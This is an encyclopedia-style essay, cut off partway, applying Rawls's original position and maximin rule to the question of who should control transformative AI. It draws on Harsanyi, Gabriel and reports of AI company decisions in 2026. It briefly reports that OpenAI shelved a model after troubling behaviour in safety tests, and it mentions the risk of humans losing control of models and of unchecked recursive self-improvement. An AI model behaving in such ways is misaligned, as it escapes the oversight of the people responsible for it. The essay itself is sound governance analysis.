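# Maximin reasoning in the original position about who controls transformative AI

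## The original position, the maximin rule and transformative AI

Maximin reasoning about control over AI concerns the rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would command the most powerful AI or live under those who do. The political philosopher John Rawls reasoned this way about society as a whole in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people agreeing on principles for their society before learning their own place in it. He argued that, if three conditions hold, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Whether his argument carries over to AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did depends on whether the three conditions hold in that case too.

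### The original position

Rawls called his imagined situation the original position and the people who choose principles in it the parties. He wanted a procedure fair enough that any principles it produced would also be fair. But people who know their own circumstances can press for rules that suit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the example of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, whose social contract is an agreement among people who know their own sex, race and property. Women and the poor could rationally sign away their political rights in exchange for the other benefits of living under a government. The result is a state in which a small class of propertied white men vote and hold office.

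Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance. Behind it, the parties do not know their class, talents, values or attitude to risk. They also do not know which generation they belong to, or their society's wealth, politics and level of development. They do know every general fact that bears on the choice, including how economies, governments and human psychology work. They also know that goods in their society are moderately scarce and that its members have conflicting aims.

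This leaves no room for bargaining, because a party who held out for better terms would not know which terms were better for them. As Rawls wrote in the revised *A Theory of Justice* (1999), all the parties have the same information and reason equally well, so the same arguments convince each of them, and one can study the agreement from the standpoint of a single person picked at random. A person enters the original position by arguing only from the permitted information, so no one needs to picture a real assembly.

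People who do not know their own values still need some basis for preferring one option to another. Rawls gave them a list of primary goods, which people need whatever their aims: rights and liberties, opportunities, powers and offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. "Powers" means the authority that goes with an office or position, not raw influence over others. The parties want as much of these goods as they can get, and they feel neither benevolence nor envy towards one another. Rawls compared them to players who want a high score, whatever the others score.

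According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, critics of Rawls's list of primary goods described ways of life in which one or another of them is of no use. A monk, for instance, might not need wealth. Rawls already had a partial answer, that nobody has to accept more than they want. He later justified the list differently, as the goods people need in order to act as free and equal citizens who can form and revise their own aims and cooperate fairly with others.

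### The two principles and the priority of liberty

Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles of justice. The first gives each person an equal right to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, speech and association, the integrity of the person, equal political rights and the protections of the rule of law. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. This last requirement is the difference principle.

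The informal argument for these principles starts from equality. No party can expect more than an equal share, and none has a reason to accept less, so they begin by dividing everything equally. They then notice that some inequalities, such as higher pay for demanding work, could make everyone better off. Since they feel no envy, they have no reason to refuse these inequalities. But anyone who would end up below the equal share can object, and those who benefit least have, in Rawls's words, "so to speak, a veto".

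The two principles come in a strict order. Once a society is able to establish the basic liberties, it may not trade a lesser or unequal liberty for greater wealth. Rawls called this the priority of liberty. He argued that the parties see themselves as people with commitments, such as religious ones, that they could not bargain away, and as people who may want to change their aims later in life. Those commitments and the freedom to change aims need protection that does not depend on what the economy would gain by removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls did not include the right to own the means of production among the basic liberties. By extension, a private company's claim to own and run powerful AI would not have this priority, while the political rights of the people living under it would.

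### The maximin rule

Rawls argued for the two principles more systematically by using the maximin rule, which comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A person who follows the rule finds the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minima. Rawls illustrated the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The person chooses the row, and circumstances beyond anyone's control determine the column. The last column, which repeats the lowest figure in each row, was added to his table.

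| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The maximin rule selects the third decision, because a sure gain of at least $500 is better than a possible loss of $700 or $800. (The 1999 edition misprints the 5 in the third row as −5. The text beside it still describes a gain of five hundred dollars.)

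The usual alternative is to weigh each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the three circumstances and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the gains from a decision, its expected gain is *p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + *p*₃*g*₃. Rawls called this the most natural rule, at least offhand. He gave no probabilities for his table, but trying some out shows when the two methods differ. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the first and second decisions each have an expected gain of about $433 and the third has one of about $633, so both methods lead to the third. If circumstance 1 has a probability of only 10 per cent and the other two have 45 per cent each, the expected gains become $830, $865 and $680. The second decision then has the highest expected gain, even though it carries the worst possible loss in the table. If circumstances 2 and 3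 are equally likely, the second decision overtakes the third when the probability of circumstance 1 falls below about 21 per cent. A person who follows the maximin rule always takes the third decision, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

That indifference to probability makes the maximin rule a bad one for most purposes. Rawls said plainly that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he gave an example where it works badly. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 2, the first option pays 0 or 2 and the second pays a half or 1, so caution may be reasonable. When *n* is a million, the rule still selects the second option, which guarantees at least a millionth of a dollar but gives up the chance of a million dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the cautious choice would be rational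 if a person needed exactly 1/*n* to stay alive. Whether the rule is sensible therefore depends on what the sums mean to the person who receives them, as well as on their size.

Rawls also described the two principles as those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place. The parties in his account lack information but are not misinformed, so they do not believe that such an enemy exists. The comparison illustrates how the maximin rule works but does not explain why people with no enemy should be so careful.

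### The three conditions

Rawls's answer was that the rule makes sense only in special situations, which have three features. He took them from the economist William Fellner. In Rawls's order, they are:

1. The probabilities of the possible circumstances are unknown, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. The person choosing cares very little, if at all, for what they might gain above the minimum that the maximin rule secures.
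3. The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Suppose the person facing the table will lose their home unless they can pay a $500 debt. The third decision guarantees enough to pay it in every circumstance. The other decisions might bring a few hundred dollars more, which would change little, but a loss would leave the person homeless. If they also have no idea how likely circumstance 1 is, the third decision is plainly sensible. A gamble would become reasonable if they had good evidence that circumstance 1 almost never occurs, urgently needed $1,400, or had enough savings to absorb the loss. Rawls accordingly held that the conditions support the rule best in combination, and in 1971 he called the rule "a maxim, a rule of thumb".

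He then argued that the original position has all three features. First, the parties have no basis for judging what their society is probably like or where they will probably stand in it. They cannot even list the possibilities. They must also be able to justify their choice to others, including descendants whose rights depend on it, and a guess about probabilities is a poor justification to give someone who fared badly. Second, Rawls claimed that the two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum. This claim rests largely on the priority of liberty, because people who put their liberties first have no wish to risk them for more wealth. Third, he argued that utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being, might in some circumstances justify serious restrictions on some people's liberty for the benefit of others, and that the parties could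 find those restrictions intolerable.

Rawls became more careful about these claims over time. In 1971 he wrote that the original position has the three features "to the fullest possible degree", and in 1999 only to a very high degree. He made a larger change to the first condition, that probabilities are unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave this condition a minor role and rested the argument on the satisfactory minimum and the intolerable alternatives. On that reading, parties with some knowledge of the odds could still have good reason to refuse the gamble. This helps anyone applying the argument to AI, about which people do make forecasts, but the minimum must then really be satisfactory and the alternatives intolerable.

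### A rule of choice and a principle of distribution

The maximin rule is easy to confuse with the difference principle, since both focus on the worst case. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, called the difference principle "the maximin principle". Rawls added to the confusion by using the name "maximin criterion" for a standard of fair distribution. But in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned that the criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule.

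The maximin rule applies to one chooser who faces several possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, so the worst may never happen to anybody. The difference principle applies to people who hold different positions in the same society at the same time, and someone actually holds the lowest one. Arrow's best-known objection therefore concerns distribution. He imagined medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. A society that always favoured its worst-off members would have to pay for these procedures. Rawls replied that just institutions do not produce such stark choices, because gains to the better-off normally help the worst-off as well. Arrow found this too convenient, with some reason, since a government can easily cut both taxes on high incomes and welfare payments.

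None of that settles whether people who don't know their own place in society should guard against the worst outcome. Rawls later separated the two arguments, using maximin reasoning to support the basic liberties and defending the difference principle on other grounds. Someone can therefore use the maximin rule to compare ways of controlling AI without committing to a view on how to share the income from AI.

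### Expected utility

The main rival to the maximin rule is maximising expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility differs from expected money because losing $800 may matter far more than gaining $800, for example if the loss means losing one's home. As Arrow pointed out, utilities already reflect a person's dislike of risk, so a defender of expected utility can be quite cautious without adopting a special rule for caution.

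The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had applied this idea to people ignorant of their place in society before Rawls published his book. Each person reasons as if equally likely to be any member of society, so the value of an arrangement is the average utility of its members. Suppose that in a society of ten people, one arrangement gives nine of them a utility of 20 and the tenth a utility of 2, for an average of 18.2. Another gives everyone 15. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first arrangement, while a chooser who follows the maximin rule prefers the second. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, argued that expected utility gives the better theory of morality and that Rawls had picked the wrong rule.

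Rawls had two replies that do not depend on probability. First, the parties do not know their own values, so they cannot work out their utilities in the ordinary sense, which is why the entries in his table are sums of money. Second, he denied that he had made the parties timid, since they do not know their own attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who loves gambling. That person might never be allowed to gamble if born into a repressive society, so even a gambler has reason to secure basic liberties first. The second reply is more persuasive, but it supports guaranteeing basic liberties and does not show that the parties should be cautious about everything else.

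### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Transformative AI*, plex, Yaakov T and Worley explain that this definition concerns effects on society, whereas terms such as "superintelligence" describe what a system can do. Some definitions recorded in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* are loose enough to include the effects that AI already has. The stricter sense is the relevant one here, because Rawls designed the original position for the institutions that shape a person's whole life, and AI on that scale would plausibly be among them.

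Applying Rawls's reasoning to transformative AI extends his theory, but some of his restrictions bear directly on the question. The parties may not use proper names in their principles. Rawls used this restriction to exclude the rule that everyone should serve the interests of Pericles, and it would also prevent the parties from giving control of AI to a particular company or president. It would not exclude a rule that gives control to whoever first builds the strongest system, because that rule contains no name. The parties would have to judge that rule by its consequences, unless the builder's claim rested only on the power to coerce, which Rawls refused to count as a basis for justice.

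The veil needs some adjustment as well. Rawls's parties do not know how far their society has developed, so they do not know whether it has advanced AI. They could still know, as a general fact, that such a technology is possible and how it may benefit those who hold it and harm those who do not. Rawls also allowed more information at later stages, such as when delegates draft a constitution that follows the principles already chosen. The question of who controls AI could come up in the original position or at the constitutional stage, provided that nobody making the choice knows whether they will be in control.

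## What control over AI means and which arrangements the parties compare

Control over AI is the authority to decide whether to build advanced AI, what to tell it to do, who may use it and when to stop it. Most people who use AI systems neither own nor control them. Control is also distinct from wealth gained through AI, and people can have either without the other. The distinction matters to the parties because Rawls's primary goods include both wealth and the powers that go with an office, so an arrangement can give people a lot of one while withholding the other.

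### Control, ownership, income and access

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separated control from ownership unusually sharply when it offered shares to the public in late 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before such a sale, describes five classes of stock. In the table, economic rights are claims on the company's profits and assets.

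| Class | Holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
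| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quoted Anthropic's warning that Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The single Class F share earns nothing, but it carries more votes than all the Class A shares together. A co-founder who gave away 98 per cent of their own stock would still have a say in how to cast those votes. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, however, the votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the holding company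 for 90 days.

Income is just as easy to separate from control. Anthropic put about 5 per cent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, which earn money but have no votes. A government could do something similar on a larger scale by paying every citizen an income from AI while one firm still made all the decisions. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argued that private innovation followed by redistribution falls short of what justice requires, because the design of AI systems affects inequality before any government collects a tax, and later payments cannot make up for every loss of self-respect. His argument is about the design of AI, but it is stronger when applied to authority over AI, because people who live on payments from a firm that nobody can check have no way to ensure that the payments continue.

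Access gives people less control than any of these. Someone with access to an AI system can give it tasks, but the company that runs it decides which tasks it will refuse, how much it costs and when to withdraw it.

All of this assumes that AI does what the people in charge tell it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see what it is doing. If people did lose control, it would matter little whether one person or many had held the authority.

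### Who decided in late 2026

One can find out who controls an AI system by asking who made an important decision about it and who could have overruled them. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the announcement, which begins "We recently decided" without identifying who "we" are. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said that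 Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Amodei described the company's safety measures as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic's board could presumably have overruled him, as boards generally can, and the trust can replace a majority of that board. The public shareholders, who had bought their shares less than two weeks earlier, had no such power, and neither did the people whose jobs or safety the next model might affect.

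OpenAI had made a comparable decision in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. Although OpenAI acted cautiously, it set the standard, tested the model and decided what to do about the result itself, so it could also lower the standard.

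The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives outsiders a larger role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are to be independent. But the accord is voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as only "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

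Independent auditors uncover information that the public would otherwise lack and that anyone checking a company needs. But they share control only if a bad finding obliges the company to change course. Under a voluntary accord, the company chooses how to respond. Anthropic likewise chooses how to respond to the embedded evaluators it has begun to work with, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees.

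Some critics thought companies should not be setting the pace at all. After Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei accepts part of this criticism. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If regulators and courts could enforce such a law against a company's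 wishes, they would hold part of the control the company now has.

No one company controls AI as a whole. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models. Yet this competition has not dispersed control, because dispersed control requires people or institutions that can check each other. A rival can build its own model but cannot stop Anthropic from training one or make OpenAI withdraw one. Amodei does describe a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. This influence may be considerable, but it lasts only as long as the other companies find it worthwhile to follow.

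### Whether the question belongs in the original position

Rawls's parties do not know what technology their society has, so they may not be able to choose a rule about AI at all. Gabriel observed that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times. Rawls considered it when assessing what justice requires in particular circumstances, after the parties had chosen their principles. On a strict reading, the parties could not adopt a principle about AI or any other particular technology.

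Gabriel's case for including AI rests on what Rawls called the basic structure of society, the main political and economic institutions and the family, to which the principles of justice apply first. Gabriel argued that people and technology together make up these institutions, and that AI already helps determine who gets bail, welfare payments and loans. He took two tests from Rawls. One is whether, without regulation, many separate private choices would add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. The other is whether a practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Gabriel concluded that AI in these institutions meets both.

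A large effect on people's lives does not by itself make something part of the basic structure, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that religion lies outside it, however deeply it shapes people, because a society can cooperate without any particular religion. Societies have also managed without advanced AI, but Gabriel's argument still applies because AI becomes part of courts, markets and welfare systems, which are necessary to a modern society. The argument is weaker for AI that a company uses only in its own laboratory. But if that AI were transformative, the authority to direct it might give its holder power over the government, and the division of political power is part of the basic structure.

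Gabriel also considered AI outside the main institutions. He drew on the social scientist Langdon Winner, who held that citizens are entitled to be consulted about a technology and to influence decisions about it when its impact is great enough. Without that right, Gabriel wrote, they would cede too much control over the future to private actors. He answered the objection that this leaves too little room for private experiment by arguing that people's freedom depends on regulating practices that could interfere with it. A right to be consulted is much weaker than a right to stop something, so his argument supports some public voice but does not settle how much authority the public should have.

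In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked what principles parties behind the veil of ignorance would choose to regulate AI. He thought they would want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. He added that the choice would depend on the form AI took, because people would want different rules for a personal assistant, a commercial product and a public service.

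These principles concern how AI should behave and leave open who should give it orders. Human control would exist even if one person had all of it. But one of Gabriel's reasons for human control suggests that control should be dispersed. Everyone behind the veil knows that they will have their own aspirations and life to lead, and a person whose life depends on someone else's decisions about AI gains little from that decision-maker being human.

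### The four-stage sequence

Rawls let facts such as a society's level of technology in by stages. There are four in all, starting with the original position, and he lifted the veil a little further at each one:

1. In the original position, the parties choose principles of justice and know only general facts.
2. At a constitutional convention, delegates who accept those principles design a constitution. They know their society's resources, economic development and political culture, but not their own place in it. Their main concern is to protect the equal liberties.
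3. Legislators make laws and economic policy. They know the full range of general facts about their society but still nothing about themselves. The difference principle does most of its work here.
4. Judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. By now everyone knows everything.

Rawls did not apply the sequence to AI, but decisions about AI can be sorted into its stages. Delegates to the constitutional convention would decide who may build or stop transformative AI and who can overrule them, because these decisions divide political power. Delegates might also need to add to the list of basic liberties. Gabriel pointed out that Rawls thought a complete list impossible without knowing a society's social, economic and technological circumstances. Gabriel suggested that AI may justify a right to privacy and protection against manipulation. Rules on audits,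 testing and the taxation of AI companies would belong to the legislative stage, as would the law that Amodei proposes. Whether a particular model is safe enough to release would be a question for the last stage. OpenAI made this kind of decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, except that it had written the standard itself.

If the whole question moves to the constitutional stage, however, the delegates would not need the maximin rule to reject a ruler who could abolish the basic liberties, because they have already accepted Rawls's two principles. They would also know more than the parties about how likely such a ruler was to behave badly, which makes it harder to claim that the probabilities are unknown.

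The maximin argument plays a larger role in the original position itself, where the parties can know that transformative AI is possible and can compare broad ways of controlling it before they have agreed on any principles. Made there, the argument may also persuade people who reject Rawls's two principles. The chosen arrangement would be turned into offices, courts and laws at later stages.

### One country or the whole world

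Rawls's parties represent the members of one continuing society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to his view that people owe one another duties of justice as members of the same political society, beyond the natural duties they owe to everyone. If this view were applied to AI, each country's citizens would decide how to control the AI developed there.

But a country could divide control carefully among its legislature, courts and regulators and still use AI to dominate its neighbours. The neighbours would be in much the same position as the subjects of a single ruler, since they would have to live with decisions they could not check.

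Gabriel's 2020 article gives three reasons for seeking global principles. First, societies differ in their ideas of justice, and some accept oppressive practices. Governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, even decent societies conflict because they hold different moral views, and AI built to follow each society's views could reproduce those conflicts. Third, AI may be hard to divide along national lines. Governments have altered the internet within their borders, for example, but its basic design still matters everywhere.

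The choice of scope affects what the parties would accept. Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American citizens behind a national veil could readily agree to this. Behind a global veil, a party might turn out to be a Chinese citizen, or to live in a country with no important AI company. Such a party would still have good reason to fear an authoritarian ruler with the strongest AI, perhaps more reason than an American, and might want the democracies to stay ahead, but would also want some protection against them.

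The global version seems closer to the purpose of the veil, because nationality is as much an accident of birth as class is, and the effects of transformative AI would cross borders. Its practical weakness is that the world as a whole has few institutions like the courts and legislature that could check whoever controls AI within a country. Gabriel looked to human rights as common ground, but he noted that people around the world agree more widely on rights against being harmed than on rights to receive goods and services. It might therefore be easier to reach a global agreement that forbids the use of AI for oppression than one that guarantees everyone an income from it.

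### An example with 1,000 people

A small example with invented numbers shows how the maximin rule applies. A society of 1,000 people, which can represent a country or the world, must choose among three ways of controlling transformative AI. Each person's wealth is measured in arbitrary units.

Under concentrated control, one person commands the AI and has wealth of 10,000. The other 999 have 100 each if that person rules well, or 5 each and no basic liberties if that person rules badly. Under dispersed control, people and institutions can check one another and limit dangerous uses. Everyone has 40 and secure liberties. Under unrestricted access, anyone may use the AI for anything. Everyone has 60 unless someone causes a catastrophe, in which case everyone has 0.

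| Arrangement | If things go well | If things go badly | Worst outcome for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | 10,000 for the ruler, 100 for each of the others | 10,000 for the ruler, 5 and no basic liberties for each of the others | 5 and no basic liberties |
| Dispersed control | 40 and secure liberties for everyone | 40 and secure liberties for everyone | 40 and secure liberties |
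| Unrestricted access | 60 for everyone | 0 for everyone | 0 |

A party behind the veil does not know who they will be, which matters only under concentrated control, or whether things will go well. The maximin rule treats both uncertainties in the same way: the party compares the worst position anyone could occupy under each arrangement, however things turn out. That position is 5 without liberties under concentrated control, 40 with secure liberties under dispersed control, and 0 after a catastrophe under the third arrangement. The rule therefore selects dispersed control. The party does not have to decide whether poverty under a tyrant is worse than having nothing after a catastrophe, because 40 with secure liberties is better than both.

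This choice gives up a lot of potential wealth. Under a good ruler, average wealth is (10,000 + 999 × 100) ÷ 1,000, or about 110, nearly three times what dispersed control provides. Even the ruler's subjects are two and a half times as rich as they would be under dispersed control, although they keep their liberties only as long as the ruler respects them. Someone who thought the ruler would very likely be good might well prefer to take the risk.

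Dispersed control differs from unrestricted access, although both involve many people. Unrestricted access lets everyone use AI and gives nobody the authority to stop anyone else. Amodei observed that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Under unrestricted access, nobody could require any safeguards. A single public programme would count as dispersed control if courts, legislators and voters could stop it in practice, so dispersed control does not require many separate AI systems.

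The table omits a ban on advanced AI because a ban is one way of using control. A lone ruler could impose a ban and later lift it in secret, while under dispersed control, lifting it might require several institutions to agree.

Even if dispersed control gave everyone 6 instead of 40, the maximin rule would still select it, although far more people would then be tempted by the chance of 100. Under Rawls's conditions, choosing dispersed control is sensible only if 40 is enough to live on well and the outcomes it avoids are intolerable. The example also favors dispersed control by giving it no bad outcome, though institutions that check one another might still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

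## The first condition: whether the probabilities are unknowable

Rawls's first condition holds when the probabilities are unknown or any knowledge of them is very insecure. Parties choosing who controls transformative AI do not know who they will be, because the veil of ignorance excludes that knowledge by definition. They also do not know how the people in control will behave, though they may have evidence about this, since the veil does not hide general facts about human behaviour. In the example of 1,000 people, a party does not know whether they will be the ruler or one of the 999 subjects, or whether the ruler will rule well.

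### Harsanyi's equal-probability assumption

Harsanyi thought that people who do not know who they will be can still use probabilities. His argument has four premises:

1. A person makes a moral judgement about a social system only by setting aside their own position in it. Someone who prefers capitalism because they are a rich capitalist, and would be a minor official under socialism, expresses a personal preference.
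2. That person should choose as if they had the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* members of society. This is the equal-probability assumption.
3. They should judge each life by the tastes of the person who lives it. Harsanyi thought this possible because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so anyone with your biology and life history would want what you want.
4. A rational person maximises expected utility.

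If the members' utilities are *u*₁, *u*₂, … *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected utility is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*, which is the society's average utility. The chooser therefore prefers the arrangement with the highest average. Under this argument, a company founder who expects to control AI would have to choose again as if they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the ruler.

Harsanyi supported the fourth premise with Bayesian decision theory, which represents a person's uncertainty by probabilities even where there are no statistics. Under this theory, anyone whose choices satisfy a few postulates acts as if maximising expected utility. One postulate is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Harsanyi illustrated the idea with a choice between two bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if that candidate does not. Anyone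 who takes the first bet treats the candidate's chance of winning as at least a half. He argued that people who follow the maximin rule likewise act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and that nothing could justify so high a probability.

### Harsanyi's examples against the maximin rule

In an example of Harsanyi's, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of leaving is death in a plane crash. Under the maximin rule, you would have to stay, however small the risk of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi added that someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

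The flight, however, meets only one of Rawls's three conditions. The traveller could hardly accept death, but accident records give a good idea of its probability, and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi's response to this defence is more troubling for Rawls than the example itself. He granted that the maximin rule sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argued that it does so only when the option it selects has the highest expected utility, or nearly the highest. If he was right, Rawls's conditions only identify cases where following the rule does no harm.

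Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns two patients with pneumonia and a single dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Harsanyi objected that the difference principle gives the dose to the cancer patient. He counted this against the maximin rule too, because he thought parties who used the rule would have to adopt the difference principle. But the example, like Arrow's medical procedures, is about distribution, not choice under uncertainty.

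### Rawls's replies

Rawls accepted that if the parties used probabilities in complete ignorance, equal ones would be reasonable. This idea goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that someone drawing a ball from one of two urns, with no information about which urn it is, should treat the two as equally likely. But Rawls objected to letting such numbers decide a fundamental question. He thought a probability can rationally justify a decision only if it rests on particular facts or reasonable beliefs about them. The parties have no such facts or beliefs, so a party's 1/*n* chance of being each of *n* people is only an "as-if" probability. He argued that relying on it indirectly assumes that average utility is what matters.

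Rawls added that we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves. He allowed an exception when objective information shows the probable gains to be so large that refusing them would seem irresponsible. A supporter of concentrated control could appeal to this exception by pointing to the enormous wealth AI may bring, but would still need objective information about how likely the subjects are to receive any of it.

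Rawls also considered whether equal probabilities could have a factual basis. The economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept utility as the standard for public policy, because over many decisions it would probably bring each of them the most. Rawls answered that this argument works only if each decision has small and temporary effects and some mechanism spreads the benefits evenly over time. Abolishing long-standing tariffs on imported food, for instance, may permanently change the relative positions of a country's landowners and industrial workers. Giving one person control of transformative AI fits Edgeworth's assumptions even less well, since there may be no later decisions in which the losers could recover.

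Much depends on whether the parties should reason from equal probabilities. Rawls imagined a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness, and that he would have chosen the average principle even at the risk of being a slave himself. The slaves cannot reply that he never took the risk, because the original position is hypothetical for everyone. They have to show that the parties would have rejected his principle. A ruler with sole control of AI could make the same argument to 999 subjects. If the parties should reason from equal probabilities, the subjects could answer only by disputing the ruler's figures.

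Rawls had another objection to Harsanyi's third premise. A person ordinarily calculates expected utility using only their own values, but Harsanyi's chooser adds up utilities that each come from a different person's values, as if the chooser had no aims of their own. This objection is serious when the values conflict, as those of a devout believer and an atheist do. It matters less for control over AI if one compares outcomes by primary goods such as liberty and wealth, which people need whatever their aims.

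### A dispute about moral ideals

Harsanyi mentioned in a footnote that the equal-probability assumption can also be interpreted as expressing the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that interpretation, 1/*n* is not an estimate, so a lack of evidence is no objection to it.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argued that Rawls and Harsanyi's disagreement comes entirely from their different moral ideals. Rawls excluded probabilities to represent people as autonomous, separate individuals who deal with one another on terms of reciprocity. Harsanyi included them because he wanted an impersonal standpoint, from which each person's utility counts only as part of the whole. On this reading, neither made a technical mistake, and decision theory cannot settle who was right. That is convincing about a party's identity, because the theorist decides what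 the veil hides and must defend that decision on moral grounds. But how people behave when no one can check them is a question of fact, whichever ideal one prefers.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) raised a practical difficulty for assuming equal probabilities. A party's chance of belonging to a social class is the number of people in that class divided by *n*, so the parties would have to know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. Weithman doubted that anyone could know this, since class sizes depend on wages, tastes and even envy. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who uses the equal-probability assumption in her own theory, had argued that such knowledge, if it existed, would not bias the parties. Weithman replied that class sizes depend on a particular society's culture, economy and technology, and that principles that took those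 features for granted could not be used to criticise them.

His practical difficulty is smaller for concentrated control, where by definition one person or a small group rules and everybody else is a subject. Parties could know roughly how many people would hold each position without knowing anything about a particular society. Their ignorance of who they will be also makes little difference, because each party is almost certain to be a subject. Under a good ruler, average wealth in the example is about 110, and the subjects' wealth accounts for 100 of that. The parties most need to know how the ruler will behave.

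### How the people in control will behave

Rawls wrote that the veil excludes all knowledge of likelihoods, but he let the parties use general facts of psychology to judge which agreements people could keep. It would be strange if they knew that much about human nature and nothing about how people tend to use power that no one can check. So for the ruler's conduct, the first condition holds only if the evidence is poor, not by stipulation.

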